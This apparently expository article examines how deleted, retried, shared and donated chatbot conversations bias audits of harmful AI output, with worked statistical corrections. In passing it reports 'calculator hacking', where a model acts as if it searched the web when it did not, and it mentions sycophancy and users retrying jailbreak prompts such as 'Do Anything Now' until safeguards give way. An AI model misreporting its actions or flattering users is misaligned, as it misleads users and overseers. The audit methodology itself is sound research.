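| What share of requests end with such an answer? | 12% | 41% |
| What share of requests produce at least one? | 20% | 41% |
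| What share of users receive at least one? | 49% | 79% |

The first figure is usually the best one for comparing two models, because it doesn't depend on how persistent the users are. For misinformation, the second may matter more, since a user who notices an error and replaces the answer is less likely to be misled. For weapon instructions, the third or fourth is the better measure of danger, because one success is enough. An auditor who finds 41% in a log of final answers has measured how often persistent users succeed, and the only mistake would be to report it as the share of outputs.

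Zhao and colleagues' figures on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, show how much it can matter whether an audit counts answers or users. In WildChat, 531 users sent a well-known jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" 2,337 times, or 4.4 times each on average. At least one of two classifiers flagged 15.8% of the answers as toxic. If every user had made 4.4 independent attempts, about 53% would have received at least one flagged answer. The real share is probably lower, because some users must have made many more attempts than others.

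Retries also depend on the first answer, although the invented examples treat them as independent. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023), researchers avoided the regenerate button because ChatGPT tended to make the new answer deliberately different from the first. This could help users replace a wrong answer with a correct one, but if the question is too hard for the model, the replacement may also be wrong. If 60% of the replacements in the first example were wrong instead of 20%, 16% of the answers in the log would be wrong instead of 12%.

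Some harmful requests are also easier to get past a model than others. In the extreme case, a tenth of them succeed on the first try and the rest never do. With up to five tries each, 1,000 requests would produce 4,600 answers, only 100 of them harmful (2.2%). In the log of final answers, 10% would be harmful, still more than four times the share among all outputs.

### How often people ask again

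WildChat also provides evidence on real retries. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) identified 275,635 requests for stories in the full dataset, including the chats missing from the public version. They looked for prompts with similar wording and linked each to its closest earlier version. In 94.2% of cases, that earlier version was in a different conversation. An auditor who looks for retries only within a single conversation would miss nearly all of these.

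Models refused about 23% of the explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others. Deshmukh and colleagues also found that, on sensitive subjects, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal repeated the refused text within two hours. The figure was 8% after answers that were not refusals, perhaps because some users wanted another version of the story.

For the average user, resending a refused prompt worked about 36% of the time. Among users who tried both a new conversation and the same one, it worked in 28% of attempts in a new conversation and 7% in the same one. A dataset that misses retries in new conversations would therefore miss the retries that work more often.

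These rates imply a much smaller bias than in the invented example. After 1,000 refusals, users would resend about 170 requests, and about 61 of those would succeed. The model would have refused 1,109 of 1,170 attempts, or 94.8%. A log with only the last answer to each request would contain 939 refusals out of 1,000, or 93.9%. The gap would grow if users kept trying or reworded their prompts more successfully. It could also be larger for requests other than stories.

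Repeated requests can skew a collection of outputs even when the model doesn't refuse. Deshmukh and colleagues compared explicit and other stories by users who had written both, counting only stories with at least five versions of the prompt. The explicit stories had 1.78 times as many versions. At that ratio, if a user had one story of each kind, about 64% of the outputs would be explicit. The ratio was still 1.54 when the researchers excluded stories with any refusals, so people weren't just trying to get past the safeguards.

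Irvine and colleagues define a "retry rate", the share of a chatbot's answers that users regenerate at least once. They don't publish the rate for Chai, but they report that choosing answers with a second model lowered it by about 8% to 9%. They treat every regenerated answer as unsatisfactory, which is a reasonable shortcut for training a chatbot. An auditor couldn't count errors this way, though, because people may also regenerate a good answer out of curiosity.

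Many users respond to a bad answer without regenerating it. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, describes users who asked about specific details, gave terse commands, complained or abandoned the topic. These reactions leave the bad answer in the log. The first example would therefore exaggerate the bias if users who noticed an error usually complained instead of regenerating the answer.

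### Chats that users chose to share

ShareChat contains only conversations that users chose to share. Yan and colleagues expect that users favored successful, interesting or novel chats, so routine tasks and failures may be underrepresented. But shocking failures can also be interesting, as the screenshots of Grok's antisemitic replies showed, so the bias could differ between these and dull factual errors.

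The Washington Post used the same kind of material in an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to August 2025. Users had created links to these chats, and the Internet Archive had preserved the pages, according to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*. The Post found that people mostly wanted advice and companionship, not help with productivity. For its breakdown by topic, staff read a random sample of 500 conversations and reported a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points, which doesn't account for any differences between shared chats and all others.

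The Post also counted about 17,500 answers that began with words such as "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as many as began with "no" or "wrong". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* presents this as evidence of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. ChatGPT may well have that tendency, but people may also prefer to share chats in which it agrees with them. If they were twice as likely to share an answer that agreed with them as one that disagreed, the ratio among all answers, shared or not, would be about five to one.

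Even a very weak preference can matter because people share so few of their chats. ShareChat has 102,740 ChatGPT conversations, while OpenAI said in 2025 that it had stored more than 60 billion records. If each record were one chat, the middle factor in the error formula from the first section, √((N − n) / n), would be about 760. If 1% of all chats contained a harmful answer, a correlation of 0.0001 between harm and sharing would raise the measured rate to about 1.8%, and a correlation of −0.0001 would lower it to about 0.2%.

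Some users who created a link may not have understood that anyone could view the chat, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. Someone who meant to show a chat only to a friend would have had less reason to hold back a private or embarrassing one.

Zhao and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, violent, hateful and similar text, on the datasets they studied:

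| Collection | Users' messages flagged | Chatbots' answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% |

Yan and colleagues suggest that ShareChat's rates are low because users filter what they share. The comparison with WildChat fits this explanation, but ShareGPT also consists of shared chats, and its rate for answers is less than a tenth of ShareChat's. Other differences between the collections, such as their dates, chatbots and cleaning rules, could therefore matter as much as sharing.

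The share of toxic answers in WildChat fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023, so the dates of the chats matter. The figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M are also imprecise because Zhao and colleagues checked only 1,000 examples.

An auditor would learn little from any of these rates about mistaken medical or legal advice. In WildChat, 88.5% of the flagged user messages were sexual.

Account exports allow a better test of whether the chats people share differ from the ones they don't. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a ChatGPT export includes the user's conversations and a list of the ones they have shared. With enough donated exports, a researcher could compare shared and unshared chats from the same people. The donors would still be volunteers, but differences in chatbot or date between separate collections would no longer confound the comparison.

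### Users who know that researchers are watching

Before using WildChat's chatbot, people had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm that the researchers could publish their chats. Yan and colleagues argue that such users may behave more respectably because they know they are being watched (the observer or Hawthorne effect). This effect should be weaker in ShareChat, since most people probably decided to share a chat only after having it.

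WildChat contains more toxic text than ShareChat, the opposite of what we would expect if the observer effect were the main difference between the two collections. WildChat's users may have felt freer than ordinary ChatGPT users, because they needed no account and their names were not attached to the chats. Zhao and colleagues warn that this anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic conversations. Users had also posted links to the service on several Reddit forums, whose members may therefore be overrepresented.

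*Trust No Bot* (2024) likewise warns that WildChat gave people an incentive to bring it sensitive or forbidden tasks. *AI Fiction in the Wild* adds that free access may have attracted people with low incomes or from countries where ChatGPT is banned. These people could differ from the average user without being more interested in harmful answers.

These explanations don't rule out an observer effect. People may have written more sexual fiction than usual because they were anonymous, while avoiding questions about their own illnesses because strangers might read the chats. An audit of WildChat could then overestimate how common explicit stories are and underestimate how common bad medical advice is. Measuring the effect separately would require giving similar people the same chatbot and telling only some of them that researchers would publish their chats, which would be hard to do ethically.

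A few heavy users can also distort WildChat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that data preparation removed 677,000 conversations from only 3,099 internet addresses, about 218 each. It also reports huge spikes in traffic late in the collection period, apparently from something other than ordinary conversation.

Counting people is difficult because one person can use several addresses and several people can share one. Deshmukh and colleagues merged addresses that had sent nearly identical prompts, but different people may have copied the same prompt from a forum. Any "per user" rate from WildChat is therefore approximate.

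Researchers can limit the influence of heavy users by counting each person only once a day. The Washington Post did this in an earlier study of nearly 40,000 WildChat conversations, using the first prompt each user sent each day, according to beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*. The rule also excludes retries later that day. It would suit a study of what people ask about, but an audit of jailbreaks that used it would miss everyone who succeeded on the second attempt.

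### When users withdraw a link

Even a public chat can disappear if the user withdraws the link. Whether a research collection still includes it depends on how the researchers obtained the text. The Post downloaded its conversations from the Internet Archive, so its data could include chats whose original pages were gone. Yan and colleagues used the Archive to find links and then opened the pages in a browser. If they opened the live pages, they missed every chat withdrawn before their visit. They don't report how many links no longer worked.

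In 2025, news that shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google's search results gave many users a reason to withdraw their links. Suppose 10,000 people had each shared one chat, and 300 of the chats (3%) contained a harmful answer. If 40% of the people who shared harmful chats and 10% of the others withdrew their links, 180 of the remaining 8,910 chats would be harmful, or 2.0%. But many people may have been more worried about personal details, such as the more than 550 email addresses the Post found in its sample. If the two withdrawal rates were reversed, 270 of the remaining 6,090 chats would be harmful, or 4.4%.

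WildChat's creators also redact users' data on request, and Deshmukh and colleagues note that the latest version lacks some users who asked to be removed. Two researchers who analyze different versions could therefore get different results from the same method. Someone with an older copy could measure the effect, but only by using data that people had asked to have removed.

The archived copies of shared chats may not last either. The AI Incident Database reports that more than 100,000 complete ChatGPT conversations were still in the Internet Archive after OpenAI had begun removing them from Google's results. At that point OpenAI had not asked the Archive to exclude them all, though the Archive would probably have agreed. Excluding them would remove harmful and harmless chats alike, and researchers would lose the earlier copies they need to identify which chats users had withdrawn.

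## Ways to measure or limit the bias

Most ways of correcting for deletion depend on information saved before the outputs disappeared, though not necessarily their text.

### Capturing outputs as they appear

The most direct way to measure the bias is to sample outputs at random as they appear, label them, and check months later which ones are still available. The labels give the true prevalence, and the later check gives the retention rates of harmful and harmless items. Researchers can sometimes use an existing early sample, as Elmas did with tweets that the Internet Archive had saved as they were posted. Researchers who have to collect data late can at least compare it with such a sample and use the sample to fill gaps.

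A chatbot company could sample one answer in 10,000 as the model writes it. Because this happens before the user reacts, the sample includes answers that users later delete or regenerate, as well as those in temporary chats. Once someone has labeled an answer, the auditor no longer needs its text, because the label and an identifier are enough for the later check.

The retention rate of harmful answers is hard to estimate precisely when the sample contains few of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, and 70 of those are still available after six months. The estimated retention rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 78%. An auditor could distinguish this from a 90% retention rate for harmless answers, but not from a 75% rate.

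Auditors can't apply this method retroactively, and outside auditors often can't apply it at all. Platforms may also require them to delete their copies. Twitter, for example, gave companies 24 hours to erase each deleted tweet. An auditor who had already labeled the tweets could still calculate retention rates without keeping any text, using deletion notices like those Torres-Lugo and colleagues recorded.

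### Sampling the deleted pool

If the deleted items still exist somewhere, the auditor can sample them separately from the retained ones and combine the two estimates by pool size:

p = (1 − m) × q + m × d

Here m is the share of items deleted, q is the prevalence in the retained pool and d is the prevalence in the deleted pool. If users have deleted 5% of chats, and the harmful share is 1% among retained chats and 3% among deleted ones, the true prevalence is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 3%, or 1.1%.

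A company that takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat could sample deleted chats during that time. It should keep them separate from the sample of retained chats. OpenAI's proposal in the Times lawsuit mixed the two, which would make any difference between them harder to detect. Anything the company never stored will be missing from both samples.

Rare harms are difficult to compare in this way. At a rate of 60 per million, 100,000 deleted chats would contain about six cases. If the harm were twice as common in deleted chats as in retained ones, the auditor would expect 12 cases but could easily find only eight or nine by chance. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the doubling only slightly more than half the time. With 250,000 deleted chats, it would detect it almost nine times in ten.

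An auditor who only wants the overall prevalence may not need to detect the doubling. Six cases in a sample of 100,000 deleted chats are consistent with a rate between 22 and 131 per million. If deleted chats are 5% of the total and the retained rate is known to be 60 per million, the overall rate is between 58 and 64 per million. So even a sample too small to show whether deleted chats are different can show that they barely change the overall rate. If half of all chats were deleted, the range would widen to between 41 and 95 per million.

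Auditors can find more cases by sampling suspicious chats more heavily and correcting for this afterward. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) suggests this for very rare failures. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million deleted chats, including 48 of the 60 harmful ones. An auditor who reads every flagged chat and 10,000 of the others will find the 48 but probably none of the remaining 12. Finding none in 10,000 is consistent with a rate of up to about three in 10,000, so as many as 300 of the 990,000 unflagged chats could still be harmful. The method is efficient for harms the classifier recognizes but provides little information about those the classifier misses.

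### Worst-case bounds

If the deleted items are gone and nobody measured them, the auditor can still calculate the most extreme possibilities. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the basic method. In an audit of harm, the lower bound assumes that none of the missing items were harmful, and the upper bound assumes that all of them were. If 10% of items are missing and 1% of the rest are harmful, the bounds are

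0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0% = 0.9%

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

The range is always as wide as the missing share, here ten percentage points. Labeling more of the retained items doesn't narrow it. The auditor also has to know how much is missing, which AI companies rarely publish.

The lower bound is often more useful because it holds however selective the deletion was. For rare harms, the upper bound is nearly useless. If 5% of chats are missing and the rate of harm in the rest is 60 per million, the true rate could be anywhere from 57 to about 50,000 per million.

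Statisticians have long complained about such wide ranges. According to Manski, William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting error estimates too large to be useful. Manski argues that researchers should accept that they can't draw stronger conclusions when the data don't support them. They can add assumptions to narrow the range, but the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the result. In the example with 10% missing, the trade-off looks like this:

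| Assumption about the missing items | Range for the true prevalence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| Harm is at most ten times as common as in the rest | 0.9% to 1.9% |
| Harm is between half and twice as common | 0.95% to 1.1% |
| Harm is equally common | 1.0% |

Knowing why items are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection, regardless of whether the person was infected. An auditor could treat chats lost in a server fault the same way. If a fault destroyed 8% of all chats and users deleted another 2%, only the deletions by users could depend on what the chats contained, and the range would shrink to between 0.98% and 3.15%.

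### Reweighting what remains

Reweighting counts surviving items more heavily to make up for similar ones that are missing. *Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* gives an example with six people, two of whom didn't give their age. One of those two is a woman who finished college, so the age of another woman who finished college counts twice. In general, each surviving item gets a weight of one divided by its group's retention rate.

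Suppose a chatbot gives 20,000 answers about health, 3% of them harmful, and 80,000 other answers, 0.5% of them harmful. The true prevalence of harmful answers is 1%. Half of the health answers and 90% of the others survive, so health answers get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of about 1.11. The table shows what happens if harmful health answers survive as often as harmless ones, less often, or more often. The other answers survive at a rate of 90% whether or not they are harmful.

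| Harmful health answers retained | Prevalence found without weights | Prevalence found with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80% | 1.00% |
| 25% | 0.62% | 0.70% |
| 75% | 0.99% | 1.30% |

Weighting removes all of the error in the first row, where deletion depends only on the topic, but only a small part of it in the second. In the third row, it makes a nearly correct estimate much worse. Users there deleted many health chats but kept more of the harmful ones, so two biases nearly canceled out, and weighting removed only one of them. The auditor can't tell from the surviving answers which row applies.

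*Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* gives two formal conditions for reweighting. The data must be missing at random, and the model that produces the weights must be correct. Manski considers the first condition rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. A company could record the language, date, model and subscription plan of every chat, but not how embarrassed the user was, which may affect whether they delete it. Reweighting is therefore safer for losses that follow a company's own rules, such as a shorter storage period for one plan, than for chats that users chose to delete.

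It also requires knowing each group's size before the deletion. An auditor can't tell that an erased chat was about health if its topic was never recorded.

### Scoring answers before the text disappears

Counting a classifier's flags as the model writes its answers protects the count from later deletions, but not from classifier errors. If the classifier flags a share c of harmful answers and a share a of harmless ones, the auditor can calculate the prevalence from the share of all answers flagged, f:

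p = (f − a) / (c − a)

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 1.79% of all answers, the prevalence is (1.79 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 1%. If the false alarm rate is really 1.5% and the auditor still assumes 1%, the auditor would estimate a true prevalence of 1% as 1.6%, and a true rate of 60 per million as about 6,400 per million.

People therefore have to check a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers while the text still exists, and repeat the check when the model or its uses change. They also have to decide in advance what to look for. If researchers discover next year that a chatbot has been recommending a dangerous drug combination, they can't use old scores for violence and self-harm to find the earlier cases.

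Auditors can also combine scores with human labels for the retained answers. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, study customer ratings, which many people never submit. A language model scores each customer's conversation, whether or not the customer left a rating. In experiments that combined real service dialogues with simulated elements, the scores narrowed the range of possible average ratings by about 89%.

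Their method allows inaccurate scores but assumes that, among customers with the same true opinion, those who left a rating and those who didn't tend to get the same scores. In an audit of deleted answers, the classifier must therefore make errors at the same rates on deleted and retained answers.

With only two categories, harmful and harmless, the assumption is enough to give a single estimate. Suppose 10% of answers were deleted and people found 1% of the rest harmful. On the retained answers, the classifier catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If it had flagged 4.16% of the deleted answers, then 4% of the deleted answers were harmful, and the overall prevalence is 1.3%. Without the classifier's scores, the overall prevalence could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%.

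The assumption could easily fail. Users may be more likely to delete harmless chats about sex or illness, and the classifier may also be more likely to flag these chats by mistake. If the false alarm rate among deleted answers were 3%, the classifier would have flagged 6.08% of them, and the auditor would estimate that 6.4% were harmful when the true figure was 4%. The overall estimate would then be 1.5%, still much closer to the truth than the upper bound is.

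Keeping a score can still compromise privacy, because a record that links an account to "suicidal planning" reveals much of what the user wanted to erase. The company could instead keep daily totals of the answers written, flagged, deleted, and both flagged and deleted. These totals are enough for the calculation above, but they can't show whether 50 flags came from 50 people or one.

### Running stored prompts again

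When a prompt survives but its answer doesn't, an auditor can give the prompt to a model again. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed a version of this to predict how a new model will behave before its release:

1. They choose user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and another model grades the answers for known ones.
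4. After the release, they apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When a misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts. Predicted frequencies were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

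The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. They also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own traffic, much as an auditor would to replace lost answers. They found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product, not from changes in what people asked.

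Tool responses are especially hard to reproduce because an answer may have depended on a website or file that has since changed. For coding agents, the OpenAI team had another model imitate the tools' responses. When this simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access, an AI judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. A company may therefore need to store far more than the prompt to make a rerun realistic.

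The main advantage of running each request once more is that the user no longer decides which answer is audited. In the earlier example of people who retry a forbidden request until it works, the measured harmful share would be about 10% instead of 41%. In a longer conversation, though, the earlier answers would still be the ones the user had kept.

The method can't replace lost prompts. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who had opted out of training. They checked their forecasts against traffic with the same exclusions, so even a perfect match would provide no evidence about the missing conversations. A rerun also measures the current model, so it can't establish what an earlier version, which the company may have retired, told a particular person.

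Outside auditors can rerun public prompts to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, reran about 100,000 WildChat conversations on five OpenAI models. For three of the models, the estimated rates of misbehavior were on average within roughly a factor of three of the real rates, but across all five, individual estimates could be off by a factor of ten. Errors were much larger for misbehavior connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

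A sample of about 100,000 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 answers. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for failures that are both rare and severe.

### Asking users to donate their chats

With data donation, researchers don't rely on the company to choose which chats to analyze. Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of their personal data. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked people to use this right and paid them $5 for their conversations. They received 138,231 conversations from 300 people in the United States and Europe, going back to December 2022. Most of these chats took place before the users knew about the study, so the observer effect should be smaller than in WildChat.

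Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used donated conversations for a safety audit. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and 15,555 of these conversations were about health. An AI judge rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of the health conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. More than half of the users with health conversations had received at least one high-risk answer.

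An export can't include chats that the user has already deleted, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't list this among their limitations. If 10% of the health chats were gone and 21.5% of the rest were high-risk, as in India, the true share among these users would be between 19.4% (if none of the deleted chats were high-risk) and 29.4% (if all of them were). High-risk answers would still be common at the lower figure.

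Deletion could also affect the rating of the chats that remain. When the judge could see what users had revealed about their health in earlier conversations, it raised about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. If the user had deleted the chat that mentioned the ulcer, the judge would probably have rated the advice as safe.

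Few people donate their chat logs. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, recruited through a company's intranet and Instagram posts that reached an estimated 2,000 people. Across both channels, only 93 people started the survey and 24 uploaded their chats. Payment helps, but in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 experienced survey workers completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history.

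Eligibility rules can add to the bias. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes light users and could also exclude heavy users who delete most of their chats.

People who donate their chat logs may have less to hide than others, which would make harm look too rare. Some projects instead recruit people who report harm, which would make it look too common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and includes only logs with signs of delusions. Such a sample can show how these conversations develop, but not how common they are.

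Researchers could measure deletion by asking volunteers to export their chats every week and comparing the files. A chat that appears in one export but not the next has probably been deleted. But volunteers might behave differently during such a study, and the exports could miss chats deleted within a week of being started.

### The privacy case against keeping deleted chats

People who delete a chat usually expect the company to erase it. If the company keeps a copy for auditors, hackers could steal it, employees could misuse it, or a court could order the company to preserve it for a lawsuit the user has nothing to do with. Some users might also stop asking about an illness or an abusive partner if they knew the company kept deleted chats.

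Removing names only partly protects privacy. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) warns that unusual wording can identify someone even in a redacted conversation, and recommends limiting access and storing less data.

European law generally supports users who want their chats deleted. Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to hold only the personal data they need, and for no longer than necessary. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in many situations, including when they withdraw the consent on which the processing depended. There are exceptions for legal claims and for scientific research or statistics, but the research exception requires safeguards and applies only if erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it. A company would struggle to justify permanently keeping every deleted chat if a small temporary sample would do.

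Donated chats raise a similar problem, even though the donors agreed to share them. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned participants in its consent form that they could not have their histories deleted later, because the researchers kept no link between people and files. This protects donors' identities but means someone who deletes a chat from ChatGPT can't also withdraw it from the study. Karnam and colleagues instead promised to delete their whole dataset within three years of finishing the project.

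Auditors can argue that they don't need an archive of deleted chats. If users delete a billion chats in a year, a random sample of 100,000 would include only one in 10,000. A company could label the sampled chats before its normal deadline for erasing them, keep the totals and delete the text on time. The company should still tell users about this and would need a legal basis for it.

This answer works well for common harms but less well for rare ones, because finding 60 cases of a harm that occurs 60 times per million chats requires searching about a million deleted chats. A classifier could do most of the searching, but people would still have to read some chats to check its errors. For rare harms, the loss of privacy may be justified only if the danger is severe or a large share of all chats is missing.

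### What an audit should report

Even an auditor who can't correct the bias can give readers enough information to judge it. An audit should report at least these three things:

| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Collection delay | When the outputs appeared and when the auditor drew the sample |
| Exclusions | Each group left out, such as temporary chats or banned accounts, and its share of all outputs |
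| Deleted share | The share of outputs gone by the sampling date, by cause if known |

A company can count deletions without keeping any text. If it doesn't know how many outputs were deleted, it should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that nothing is missing.

Suppose a company reports that 1% of the answers it sampled from one month were harmful. It also reports that it drew the sample three weeks after the month ended, that users had deleted 6% of the month's answers by then, and that it excluded another 3% because they came from temporary chats. Readers can calculate that, apart from sampling error, between 0.91% and 9.91% of the month's answers were harmful. If the company had also labeled a random sample of the deleted answers before erasing them and found that 2% were harmful, the range would narrow to between 1.03% and 4.03%.
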